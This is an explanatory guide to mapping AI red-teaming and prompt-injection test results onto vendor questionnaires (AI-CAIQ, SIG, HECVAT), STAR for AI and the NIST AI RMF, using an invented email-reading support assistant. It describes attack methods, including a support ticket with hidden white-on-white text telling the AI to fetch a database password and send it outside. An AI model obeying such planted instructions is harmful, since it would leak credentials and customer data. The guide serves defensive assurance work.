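# Mapping AI security test results to buyer questionnaires, the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001

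## Security tests, control statements and mappings: the basics

Companies that sell AI products often have to show buyers that those products are secure. They do this partly with security tests, in which people or programs attack the product and record what happens, and partly by answering long lists of questions and requirements. Some of these lists are questionnaires from buyers. Others come from standards bodies, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. Mapping means matching test results to items on the lists, so that a seller can claim that a particular result answers a particular question. This saves repeated work because the lists overlap. However, sellers can also overstate what a result shows, since a test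 covers how one system behaved on one occasion and many of the questions are broader.

### Who asks and who answers

A buyer asks for evidence because the seller keeps the model, its instructions and its logs, so the buyer can see very little for itself. Yet it is about to hand over customer data and may let the product act in its name. More buyers now check the security of AI tools before deploying them. In the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations had a process for doing so, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all respondents, 40% review their tools periodically, 24% do so once, and roughly a third have no process. These figures don't measure the quality of the processes.

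A buyer's procurement team and lawyers usually ask the security questions. The National Law Review's *Pre-Contract Due Diligence and Operational Safeguards for AI Vendor Engagements* (2026) advises them to bring in IT staff or outside advisers where the security review needs it. It also advises them to request the results of red teaming (testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would) and check whether the testing resembles their own use. For instance, a vendor may have tested a model as a consumer chatbot but be offering it for decision support in healthcare. The article also recommends finding out whether the vendor gives notice of model updates and lets customers try a new version first. It treats general information security certificates, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, as a baseline that is generally not sufficient.

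Security or compliance staff tend to write the seller's answers, and they may not have run the tests they cite. They may also be unable to answer some questions firsthand, because many AI products send their text to a model that another company operates, and the seller knows that model only through its maker's documents. The Japan AI Safety Institute, in its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), warns that a secure and well-tested outside model does not guarantee that the system around it is secure, and recommends test attacks on the whole system.

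### Controls, mappings and who does the checking

Most items on the lists concern controls. NIST's glossary defines a *security control* as a safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. In everyday use, people apply the word interchangeably to the measure itself, such as a rule that a member of staff must approve any refund above a certain sum, and to the sentence in a framework that calls for such a measure. A test can show the rule failing or holding under attack, but the sentence may also call for an owner, a written policy or a yearly review, and no attack on the product will produce evidence of those.

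A mapping is a statement that a piece of evidence, or an item in one document, answers an item in another document. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes a method for recording such relationships between documents at different levels of detail. A table of these relationships is called a crosswalk. Sellers also map evidence to documents, for example by writing "see penetration test report, page 9" next to question 47 of a buyer's questionnaire.

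The weight that evidence deserves depends partly on who gathered it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's vocabulary standard, classifies checks by the checker's relation to the thing being checked. A check by the seller is a first-party activity, or self-assessment. This includes a check by a consultant acting on the seller's behalf and under its control, so a red-team report from an outside firm may still be self-assessment. A check by the buyer, or by someone working for the buyer, is second-party. A check is third-party only if the checker is independent of the seller and has no interest in using the product.

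An audit, in the same vocabulary, gathers information about something and judges objectively how far it meets requirements set beforehand. Any of these parties can carry one out, so the word "audited" means little until the buyer knows who did the audit and against which requirements. Certification is narrower. ISO's *Conformity assessment* page defines it as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Outside certification bodies provide this assurance; ISO does not. A seller's own formal statement is called a declaration, and a completed questionnaire is close to one. Neither a certification nor a declaration is by itself a contractual or legal guarantee, according to a note in the ISO/IEC standard reproduced on Gaia-X's *Attestation* page.

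A certificate also covers only what was audited. An auditor who certifies a company's management system (the policies, roles, procedures and reviews by which it runs an area of its work) has examined how people organise that work. The certificate does not show whether anyone attacked the product or how the product fared.

### The main tests

In a conventional penetration test, a tester tries to break in through ordinary software, such as login pages, servers and the interfaces that connect programs. NIST's guide to technical security testing (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2008) lists finding vulnerabilities and verifying compliance with a policy among the purposes of such testing. AI products still need this kind of test, and in places they need it more. The *AI security testing* guide from the OWASP AI Exchange, an open project on AI threats and defences, recommends sending forged commands straight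 to the software that carries out an AI agent's actions, without going through the model. This matters because prompt injection can override a restriction written only into the model's instructions. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input, directly or in a document it reads, that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. But a penetration test that excludes the model provides no evidence about how the model handles such text.

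In an automated scan, a tool attacks the model by sending it a stored collection of attack texts, one after another, and scores the responses. This covers known attacks quickly, and another tester can repeat it. However, the scan cannot go far beyond the stored collection and isn't tailored to the particular system's weak spots. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that scans produce many false positives, which are failed attacks that the tool counts as successful, and wants experts to verify the reported successes by hand.

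In manual red teaming, those experts attack the system themselves and adapt each attempt to the last response, which is closer to what a real attacker does. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) notes that manual work is slow and expensive, that it varies with the person, and that few companies can afford to repeat it often. The Japanese guide combines the methods. Testers first try known types of attack on single prompts to learn which ones get through. They use those to build attacks that fit the system, then run them against the whole system to see whether a bad response from the model leads to harm further on, in a database or a payment. In March 2025 the institute treated AI agents that invent their own attacks as a supplement to the human experts.

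Work labeled "red teaming" varies widely in quality. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* is meant to help buyers tell serious adversarial testing from "jailbreak-only" services. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its own safety rules. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* highlights warning signs from the criteria, including stock jailbreak collections passed off as original work, promises of complete coverage, and severity scores that the vendor cannot explain.

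A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so it is useful for comparing models but much less informative about one product as one company uses it. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST lists procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. It recommends benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time or expertise, but accepts that benchmarks cannot meet every objective. Benchmarks and red teaming differ enough that NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluation bodies, excluded red teaming, even when automated, from its best practices for automated evaluations. A seller can therefore follow those practices in full and report an "automated evaluation" without ever having attacked its product.

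With all of these methods, the test's design determines what the testers can find. *AI Red Teaming Design*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, uses a bank as an example. Testers who bring lockpicks can test the building's doors, but the lockpicks will give them away if the plan was to talk their way past the staff. If the bank is mainly worried about intruders who talk their way in, and the testers spend their time on the locks, the bank ends up with a false sense of security.

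### What a test report should contain

A usable report gives at least the system's version and configuration, the attacks the testers tried, the number of attempts, the criterion for success and the date. If any of these is missing, the reader has to guess what the numbers mean.

A test report should record the configuration along with the model version, because the same model can behave quite differently with other instructions, other tools or a filter in front of it. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends that testers use the model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings that customers will get, and send their attacks through the product's normal interface so that the test includes its filters. If the testers worked on a development copy instead, the report should record that. It should also record how much they knew about the system's internals, because an attacker with inside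 knowledge has an advantage.

The number of attempts matters because language models do not always give the same output for the same input, so an attack that fails once may work later. The Japan AI Safety Institute asks testers to set a clear criterion for success and a number of repetitions to match, and the OWASP AI Exchange asks for rates instead of a single pass or fail. The usual rate is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal by the test's own criterion. Srivastava and colleagues warn against comparing this rate across different applications, and add that a banking chatbot's rate can mislead if the attacks have nothing to do with banking.

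The same attack can yield different success rates depending on the test's own criterion for success. In an example from the OWASP AI Exchange, an attacker files a support ticket with an instruction in white text on a white background, telling the AI system to fetch the main database password and put it in the reply. The suggested check is whether the system calls the tool that retrieves the password and then takes an action that sends data outside. A tester who looked only for the password in the written reply could miss a leak by another route, while one who counted every suspicious-sounding reply would report successes that harmed nobody. A report therefore has to state which criterion was used and who or what applied it. Where a second AI model did the judging, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's federal industry department, calls for reporting the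 judge's version and prompt, and how far people checked its verdicts.

ISED also advises evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and the limits of their findings. The OWASP AI Exchange goes further on limits, telling testers to list the threats they did not test because "coverage gaps are findings". Neither body expects a seller to give every attack text to every buyer. ISED says evaluators should keep working jailbreak methods out of public reports and share them only with parties who need them, and the Japanese guide calls for strict protection of the whole red-teaming report. A seller who leaves the attack texts out of a summary is therefore not necessarily being evasive, but has less excuse for leaving out the date or version.

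### A support assistant, and four kinds of claim

The running example is an invented support assistant that reads customers' email and can issue refunds. Its security test included 400 prompt-injection attempts, of which an automated judge (a program that classifies each attack as successful or unsuccessful based on its outcome) marked 12 successful. The testers also made 200 attempts to obtain another customer's data, and the judge marked none successful. The test covered one model version on one date.

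The seller of this assistant can make four kinds of claim about its security. This classification is specific to this reference and does not come from any standard.

| Kind of claim | What the seller might write | What would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity | "We carried out a prompt-injection test on the assistant." | A dated record of the test |
| Process | "We test each release for prompt injection, act on the results, and keep doing so." | The written procedure, with records from several releases that show staff following it |
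| Result | "On the test date, 12 of 400 prompt-injection attempts on this version succeeded, by an automated judge's count." | The full test report |
| Protection | "The assistant resists the prompt injection it will meet in use." | No single document; at best a body of tests, design evidence and experience in operation |

Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the next. If a company ran its test once because a large customer insisted, and has no plan to run another, the record of that test proves the activity but does not support the process claim. A good process also does not guarantee a good result. A team can test every release and find each time that a third of the attacks succeed, and its procedure document will look the same as that of a team whose product resists attacks well.

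The step from a test result to a claim of protection is the largest, and probably the one readers most often take without noticing. Zero successes in 200 attempts describes only those 200 attempts. Real attackers choose their own methods, have more time, and may face a later version of the model. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that the failure of every attack in an exercise does not guarantee that real attackers will also fail.

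Evidence for one of the four claims does not always support the earlier ones, though. A full report of the result also proves that the test took place, so it supports the activity claim, but it does almost nothing to support the process claim. A short answer can also hide which claim the seller is making. Suppose a buyer asks "Do you test for prompt injection?" and the seller ticks "yes". The seller may mean that it ran a test last spring, but the buyer may assume that testing is a standing practice, and a hurried manager who sees the answer later may conclude that the product is safe.

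ISO/IEC's vocabulary distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or results already obtained is true, while validation confirms only that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An outsider with the logs could verify that the judge marked 12 of 400 attempts successful. The claim that the assistant will resist next month's attackers is about the future, so evidence can show at most that it is plausible.

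## Buyer questionnaires: AI-CAIQ, SIG and HECVAT

Some buyers write their own security questions, but many start from a standard questionnaire that an industry body maintains. Three of these now cover AI. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, publishes the AI-CAIQ for AI services. Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for companies that manage supplier risk, publishes the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire. Colleges and universities use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), which EDUCAUSE, a higher-education technology association, maintains with partners. The SIG and HECVAT are general supplier questionnaires with added AI questions. The AI-CAIQ covers attacks on AI systems in the most depth, but a "yes" to most of its questions is a claim about the supplier's processes, so a test report seldom answers a question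 in full.

### From a control to a question

The questions in the AI-CAIQ (AI Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire) come from the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a catalogue of controls. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) reports 247 control objectives in 18 domains and 320 questions in the AI-CAIQ. The CSA built the matrix on its older catalogue for cloud services, so much of it covers areas such as physical security, staff and encryption keys. A separate Model Security domain has 13 controls for threats such as model poisoning, prompt injection and unauthorised access to the model. The CSA also publishes mappings from the matrix to other frameworks, including NIST's and ISO/IEC 42001.

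Turning a control into a question mostly means rephrasing it. The *Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire v4.0.2*, the parent form for cloud services, prints the two side by side. Its first control requires a company to establish, document and approve its audit policies, among other things. The matching question asks whether the company has policies, procedures and standards "established, documented, approved, communicated, applied, evaluated, and maintained". The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), the AI form, gives a shorter example: "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" There are more questions than controls, so some controls must produce more than one.

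The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025), an entry for an insurance software product, describes the AI-CAIQ as a set of "Yes/No questions". The AI-CAIQ's parent form also allows "not applicable" and leaves space for a justification, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Dedicated Inference, Managed APIs, Training* (2026). The AI-CAIQ has a section where the seller justifies its answers and provides evidence.

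Sellers can report test results with their numbers in that section, but how much they write there varies. In version 4.0.2 of the parent form, the column for describing how the provider implements a control is labelled "Optional/Recommended", so a provider could submit a complete form with only bare answers. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), the CSA's guide to the AI form includes rules on ownership, evidence and documentation. Buyers will usually learn more from the justifications than from the answers beside them.

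Two sellers who both present an AI-CAIQ may have used different versions of the form and answered different questions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Filling in the AI-CAIQ* (2025) names v1.0.2 as the version that companies could then submit to the CSA's public registry, and v1.1 followed in June 2026.

### Who is responsible for which part

The CSA divides responsibility for an AI product among five roles. The model provider develops and trains the model. The application provider builds the product that people use. The AI customer uses the product and is responsible for controls inside its own organisation. The cloud provider hosts everything, and the orchestrated service provider runs the platform that connects models to a company's other systems. In the running example, the seller of the support assistant is the application provider, the company whose model it uses is the model provider,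 and the buyer is the AI customer.

A completed form should show who is responsible for each control. According to SecurityScorecard, a company that rates suppliers' security, a provider can mark a control in the parent questionnaire as its own, the customer's, a third party's or shared. For the AI matrix, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) tell auditors to confirm that the seller has gone through every control and recorded, with reasons, whether it owns the control, inherits it from a supplier or leaves it to the customer.

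For example, a "yes" on the control for training pipeline security can mean either that the seller checked its model provider or that it secured its own training. If the seller only uses another company's finished model, the control is not directly applicable under the guidelines. The auditor then looks at whether the seller checked the provider, for instance by reading its contracts, certificates and audit reports. If the seller fine-tuned the model (trained it further on its own data), it is directly responsible for the security of that work.

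The same division applies to test evidence. The CSA publishes separate *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), and a model provider may have extensive red-team results. The seller can cite those results as evidence about its supplier, but it still needs its own test of the whole assistant.

Customers have duties as well. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* direct auditors to check whether a customer requires its vendors to provide evidence that they have resolved problems. A customer can also invalidate a seller's test result by changing the configuration. If the seller tested the assistant with a refund limit of 50 dollars and the customer raises the limit to 5,000, the customer is running an untested configuration.

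### What a "yes" claims

A seller who answers "yes" to a question commits to meeting the control behind it. The CSA's auditing guidelines for application providers list what an auditor should look for. The controls and the guidelines often differ in how much they require.

Control AIS-05, on application security testing, calls for a testing strategy with "criteria for acceptance of new information systems, upgrades and new versions". A seller who answers "yes" is claiming to have a process. Under the guidelines, auditors check that the strategy covers threats such as prompt injection and leaks through the model's output, that automated tests run as part of each release, and that the company tracks results and fixes what it finds. A single report on the support assistant is only one entry in that record, and it doesn't include the acceptance criterion. Twelve successes in 400 attempts is 3%,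 and whether 3% is good enough to release depends on a threshold the seller should have set beforehand. If nobody set one, the seller has run a test but doesn't have the strategy the control describes.

MDS-06 requires processes to "assess adversarial threats specific to each AI model". This too is a process claim, and it concerns only analysis, so a seller could truthfully answer "yes" even if its analysis found the product badly exposed. The right evidence is a written threat analysis that ranks the ways an attacker could get in and that staff update when the product gains features. For the assistant, hidden instructions in incoming email belong near the top of the list because anyone can send it an email. A red-team report helps a little, since it shows which attacks the testers tried, but often not why they chose them or what they left out.

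The next control, MDS-07, comes closest to a protection claim. It calls for measures for "Model Hardening to mitigate relevant adversarial attacks", where hardening means changing a model to make attacks less effective. An application provider usually cannot change another company's model, so under the guidelines, auditors look at the protections around it, such as input checks and output filters, and the procedures for testing them. A seller with such protections can answer "yes". A buyer may well take this to mean that the product withstands attack, but the word "mitigate" does not specify how effective the protections must be.

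The 12 successes in 400 attempts don't show how much the protections mitigated either, because there is no result for the same attacks with the filters switched off. If 90 had succeeded without the filters, the drop to 12 would be evidence that the filters work against that set of attacks. If only 13 had succeeded, the filters would be doing almost nothing, but the seller would still report "12 of 400".

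Two more controls, AIS-09 and AIS-10, cover input and output checks. The company must "validate, filter, modify or block, as necessary", harmful inputs and outputs, in line with its own policies and the law. The company therefore sets much of the standard itself, and the seller of the assistant can answer "yes" despite the 12 successful attacks because the control doesn't require perfect filtering. The guidelines go further and call for periodic red teaming that includes attacks in several languages and in media other than text, and for evidence that the findings led to improvements. If all 400 attempts were in written English, the report provides no evidence about attacks in Spanish emails or in text inside an image.

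One output danger the guidelines list is excessive agency, which they explain as autonomous harmful actions. An improper refund issued by the assistant would be an example. The 200 failed attempts to obtain another customer's data are good evidence about one kind of output problem, but they don't test whether the assistant issues improper refunds. A seller answering this question should also cite the prompt-injection attempts if those attackers were trying to get money.

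Several controls cover remediation, or fixing what a test found. AIS-07 requires a process for fixing vulnerabilities in the application, and A&A-06 requires a corrective action plan for audit findings. Because A&A-06 refers to audit findings, a seller that treats red-team results as engineering notes could leave them out of the plan. An auditor should be able to trace each finding to a plan with an owner, dates and proof of completion. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) add that companies should retest after a fix, possibly with another round of red teaming, and keep the results from before and after.

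The original test report can't support an answer about remediation because it records the product before the repair. The assistant's seller would need to show what it did about the 12 successful attacks, which might have one cause or several. Rerunning those attacks would show that the exact texts no longer work, but a seller could achieve that by blocking the texts. A retest that also included new variations of the attacks would be more convincing.

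TVM-07 requires penetration testing by "independent third parties", so a seller can't count its own staff's test of the assistant, however thorough. An outside firm's yearly test of the login pages and servers fits the control's wording even if it never touched the model, but the guidelines expect an application provider's penetration tests to assess prompt injection. A buyer who sees "yes" should ask for the scope page of the latest report to check whether the test covered prompt injection.

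### The SIG and HECVAT

The SIG covers much more than AI. In its comments to the US Treasury, *Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Services Sector* (2024), Shared Assessments said it supports hundreds of companies and thousands of practitioners in supplier risk. For years the SIG was an Excel workbook. In March 2026, Shared Assessments (2026) announced that SIG Evolution would replace the workbook but keep the same content, structure and assessment method.

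Small changes between editions can still break a mapping. According to LogicGate (2026), which sells compliance software, the 2026 edition of the shorter SIG Lite has a few new questions, some slight rewording and new question numbers. If a seller keeps a table that matches question numbers to pages of its test reports, the renumbering may make those matches wrong.

According to State of AI's *When a Customer Sends You an AI Questionnaire*, the SIG gained a dedicated AI section in its 2026 edition. A completed SIG may therefore not include the AI questions, so sellers should ask which edition a buyer is using and whether the buyer has included that section.

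HECVAT has a narrower audience. Higher education groups created it in 2016, and EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4* (2025) announced a version with new and updated questions on AI and privacy. Campus Technology's *Educause HECVAT Vendor Assessment Tool Gets an Upgrade* (2025) reported that community volunteers wrote the AI questions. According to SaltyCloud's *What Is the HECVAT?*, the current version, 4.1.6, has 321 questions in seven sections. That makes it about as long as the AI-CAIQ, but it also has to cover accessibility and general privacy.

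Some of HECVAT's AI questions are about whether and how a product uses AI, not how well it resists attack. HECVAT Pro's *Machine Learning (ML) Implementation Status*, part of an unofficial guide, describes a question on whether the vendor uses machine learning or plans to add it in the coming year. HECVAT Pro's *AI Processing of Institutional Data* describes another, on whether AI handles the institution's data. Attacking the product would not answer either question. Both are still worth asking, because a university that doesn't know a product contains AI won't think to ask how the AI was tested.

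A third question, AISC-04, covers input checks, as AIS-09 does in the AICM. As HECVAT Pro paraphrases it, the vendor should explain how it checks what users type or upload before the AI receives it, including malicious prompts and oversized inputs. The AICM control refers simply to "input". The difference could matter for the support assistant, because a seller that filters its chat window but not its incoming email might feel entitled to answer "yes" to a question about what users type or upload, although email is the easier way in for an attacker. HITRUST, an organisation that certifies information security, closes this gap in a draft requirement for AI systems that covers all inputs, whatever their form or source, and expressly includes attachments and inputs from other systems.

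HECVAT also differs in that the reviewing institution scores the vendor's answers in the same file. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Higher Education* describe a "lite" review in which staff look only at the questions with an asterisk, add notes, and use overrides to change a question's compliance rating or importance. A reviewer can therefore change the rating of a "yes" that has a weak explanation. In a lite review, however, staff may never read a detailed answer to a question without an asterisk.

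### What STAR for AI adds

A seller can publish its completed AI-CAIQ through STAR for AI, an assurance programme that the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched in October 2025. The programme has two levels, with an optional extra at Level 1.

At Level 1, the seller publishes its self-assessment in the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) registry. The CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* states that this involves no third-party audit. Publication gives the seller a reason to be careful, because customers, competitors and former employees can read the answers and may know when one is false, though most of them have never seen the test reports.

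The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* describes Valid-AI-ted, the optional extra, as an automated, AI-driven service that analyses a company's Level 1 submission, gives the company scores and suggestions for improvement, and adds a badge to its registry entry. The service grades the submission without testing the product against attacks. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) introduced the version for cloud services, it kept the detailed scores private to the submitter and let non-members correct and resubmit their answers up to ten times, with no limit for members. A company could use those attempts to fix real gaps or just to write better answers, and the badge would look the same.

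Level 2 involves outside review, but what is reviewed has changed since the programme began. Under the first version, from November 2025, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed AI-CAIQ and a Valid-AI-ted score, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. The certificate came from an independent body but covered the company's management system. None of the three was an auditor's assessment of the AICM controls themselves.

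The CSA has since set requirements for certification bodies that assess companies against the AICM as part of an ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 audit. It has also given auditors a maturity model for scoring how effectively a company implements and manages the controls. The CSA's *Submission Guide* (October 2026) accepts either certificate or both, and mentions a separate attestation that combines the AICM with a SOC 2 report. A buyer who sees "Level 2" should therefore ask when and by which route the company obtained it.

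An audit of the controls strengthens a seller's claims about its processes, because an auditor who follows the CSA's guidelines will look at red-team reports, repair records and retests that the seller may be unwilling to send to every buyer. But the maturity score measures how well a company manages a control, so a high score is not evidence that few attacks succeed.

### How a limited test becomes a broad assurance

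Much of the problem is that one answer has to cover many conditions. The first question in the parent CAIQ covers seven actions, from establishing to maintaining, for each of three things (policies, procedures and standards), which makes 21 conditions. A strictly honest company answers "yes" only if it meets all 21, but a company that meets 17 will be tempted to answer "yes" anyway. The opening of MDS-07, "Define, implement, and evaluate processes, procedures, and technical measures", contains nine conditions.

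Compound questions are worse when they join different kinds of claim. Suppose a buyer's own form includes the question "Are your models tested and protected against prompt injection?" The seller of the assistant has a report that supports "tested". It ticks "yes" and attaches the report, which then appears to support "protected" as well. The seller may not have meant to mislead anyone, since the form has one box for both claims.

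A "no" can also mislead. If a question is about documented testing, a small company that attacks every release but has never written the procedure down should answer "no", and so should a company that has never run a test. A buyer who compares only the answers can't tell the two apart, and the small company loses points for answering honestly.

The details then disappear one step at a time. The tester's report on the assistant records 12 successes in 400 attempts on one version, as counted by an automated judge. A security manager summarises this as "tested for prompt injection; some issues found". A compliance officer with 320 questions to answer turns the summary into a "yes". The buyer's spreadsheet converts the "yes" into points, and the person who signs the contract sees only a total, without the 3% success rate, the version or the date. Yet nobody in the process has written anything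 they would consider false.

CyberVadis, which assesses suppliers' security, lets vendors speed up questionnaires by having an AI system draft answers from their documents. Its guide, *Using AI prefill to complete your questionnaire faster*, warns that if a vendor submits a wrong draft uncorrected, CyberVadis will score the answer as declared. Vendors can also start from stock answers. Wolfia's *How do you prevent prompt injection attacks in your AI features?* offers one for security teams to adapt. It suggests describing layers of defence and confirming that the company tests them adversarially. This is sensible advice for a company that does those things, but a vendor could use the wording before anyone has tested the product.

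Buyers also use AI to review vendors' answers. In August 2026, EDUCAUSE (2026) ran a session on using generative AI to analyse HECVAT responses and draft follow-up questions. It also covered the risks and the parts of a review that people should handle. Such tools could help an overworked reviewer notice that a "yes" answer has no date to support it, but they have only the vendor's own statements to work from. UpGuard, which sells supplier-risk software and so has a commercial interest in the point, stresses that every CAIQ answer is the vendor's own attestation, not verified evidence.

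Other assessment designs lose less information. SANS, a security training organisation, has a self-assessment that grades AI practices from 0 to 5 and caps any capability at 2 unless the company can point to a document, policy or metric. HITRUST breaks its requirements into numbered elements and gives assessors procedures for examining each one. A buyer can get some of the same benefit by splitting the compound question about the assistant into three. When did you last test the version we would use? How many attempts did the testers make, and how many succeeded? What did you change afterwards? The seller can answer all three from its records, and the buyer will easily notice a vague reply to any of them.

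### The case for questionnaires

Questionnaires are still useful despite all this, because for many buyers the realistic alternative is to ask nothing. A college with two people in its security office can't red-team every product a department wants to buy. EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* page presents HECVAT as a way to see a vendor's security, privacy, accessibility and compliance in one place and decide faster. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* describe it as an efficient way for vendors to show their data protection practices to the whole sector. A vendor that would otherwise face many different forms can prepare most of its answers once.

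A shared form also makes sellers easier to compare, because they all answer the same questions. This works best for plain facts, such as whether a product uses AI or who is responsible for a control. It works less well for test results, since two sellers who both answer "yes" may have run very different tests. Buyers lose some of this advantage when they add their own questions. State of AI reports that large buyers now add 20 to 40 AI questions to their standard security review, though it is a weak source for the figure.

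Questionnaires also cover matters that no attack on a product can test, such as whether the seller has a named person in charge of repairs and whether it will tell customers about a breach. For these, a written answer with a supporting document may be the best evidence a buyer can get before signing.

Finally, the answer is in writing, with a date and the seller's name on it, so a year later it is easier to hold the seller to it than to a salesperson's remark that the assistant is "fully tested". A buyer can also make the answers part of the contract, so that a false one may have legal consequences. This gives the seller a reason to use the justification section for results it can prove, such as "Yes; in our last test, 12 of 400 prompt-injection attempts on the current version succeeded, and we are fixing the causes", even if a bare "yes" may look more impressive.

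## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: what its security outcomes ask for

A seller can also present its testing in terms of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which lists outcomes that should be true of an organisation and its AI systems, rather than questions to answer. The main security outcome, Measure 2.7, is that someone has evaluated the system's security and documented the findings. A test report is good evidence of this, but Measure 2.7 sets no standard for the findings, so a seller can satisfy it even if its product fails most of the tests.

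### Four functions and 72 outcomes

NIST released version 1.0 of the framework on January 26, 2023, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Security is one of several subjects the framework covers, and NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) also describes trustworthy AI as reliable, safe, transparent, explainable, fair and protective of privacy. NIST wrote the framework for organisations of every size and sector, and using it is voluntary unless a contract, law or customer requires it.

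NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts its outcomes into four functions. Govern covers the organisation as a whole, including its policies, roles and training. Map covers working out what a particular system is for, where people will use it and what could go wrong (it is unrelated to mapping evidence to a framework). Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers what the organisation does about the risks it has found. Each function divides into categories and then into numbered subcategories, which are the outcomes. There are 72 subcategories, 22 of them in Measure.

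NIST states that the actions in the framework "do not constitute a checklist". An organisation may apply every subcategory or choose among them. Once it has some governance in place, it may take the functions in any order, although NIST expects most users to start with Map. The framework has no pass mark, and NIST issues no certificate for it. A company could therefore say "We follow the NIST AI RMF" whether it applies all 72 subcategories or only a few. A buyer will learn more by asking which subcategories the seller applied to this product and what records it kept.

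The framework leaves the threshold to the organisation because the same text has to cover a hospital's diagnostic system and a shop's spam filter, and no single threshold would suit both. Under Map 1.5, the organisation determines and documents its own risk tolerances. For the support assistant, the seller would record there the rate of successful prompt injections it will accept.

### Measure 2.7: "evaluated and documented"

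Under Measure 2.7, a system's "security and resilience – as identified in the map function – are evaluated and documented". This wording describes the organisation's work and sets no standard for how well the system must perform. If 300 of the 400 attacks on the assistant had succeeded, the seller would still have evaluated the assistant's security and documented the result, so the report would fit the wording as well as the real one does.

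Measure 2.7 also does not specify how often to test. It lacks the word "regularly", which appears in Measure 2.6, on safety. However, NIST's introduction to the Measure function recommends testing before deployment and regularly during operation. A seller whose only test report is two years old could defend a claim to meet the wording of 2.7, but could hardly defend a claim to follow the Measure function.

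The phrase "as identified in the map function" means the seller has to find the security risks while it answers more general points, because none of the Map subcategories is specifically about security. Map 1.1 covers the system's purpose and setting, Map 4.2 covers the controls on its components (including any model from another company), and Map 5.1 covers the likelihood and size of each possible impact. For the support assistant, the seller's records under these subcategories should show that strangers can email it and that it can pay out money and read customers' data.

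A test counts towards 2.7 if it helps evaluate the security risks the seller identified. The 400 prompt-injection attempts do if the testers hid instructions in incoming email and tried to obtain refunds. If they instead typed everything into a chat window and tried to make the assistant insult its owner, the results would be real but wouldn't evaluate those risks.

This dependence on Map can also benefit a careless seller. If nobody thought about instructions hidden in email attachments, attachments are not a mapped risk, and a test that ignores them still fits Measure 2.7. NIST tries to prevent this by recommending that organisations involve outsiders in the Map work and repeat it as risks change. Measure 3.1 also calls for ways to track unanticipated risks. These steps don't guarantee that a seller noticed a particular danger, so a buyer with time for only one extra document should probably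 ask for the risk analysis behind the test.

Measure 2.7 also covers resilience, which attack tests often leave out. The *Measure* chapter of NIST's Playbook, a companion to the framework with explanations and suggestions for each subcategory, defines resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. Security includes resilience, along with avoiding attacks, protecting against them and responding to them. The assistant's report shows how many attacks got through, but not how long the seller would take to notice a run of fraudulent refunds, stop them and restore service, so it covers only part of 2.7.

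### Why Measure 2.6 is harder to meet

Measure 2.6 has much stronger wording. It requires that the system "is demonstrated to be safe", that its remaining risk stays within the organisation's tolerance, and that it can fail safely. Measure 2.5 likewise requires a demonstration that the system is valid and reliable. For security, NIST requires only evaluation. One plausible reason is that nobody can demonstrate security against attackers who haven't yet chosen their methods, though unforeseen accidents pose a similar problem for safety.

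The difference matters when a seller, or a testing tool that labels its results with subcategory numbers, files a security test under 2.6. If the seller of the assistant had set a tolerance of 1% for successful prompt injections and the actual rate was 3%, the report would support 2.7, but under 2.6 it would be evidence that the assistant should not be in use. With a tolerance of 5%, the same result would have been within the limit, so "demonstrated to be safe" depends partly on a number the organisation chose for itself.

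Whether an improper refund is a safety matter is also debatable. The Playbook discusses 2.6 in terms of systems that may endanger human life, health, property or the environment, in settings such as transport and manufacturing. Stolen money is arguably a loss of property, but most readers would call it a security problem. A seller that files the injection test under 2.7 avoids this dispute and does not imply that the system has been demonstrated to be safe.

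### NIST's suggestions for red teaming

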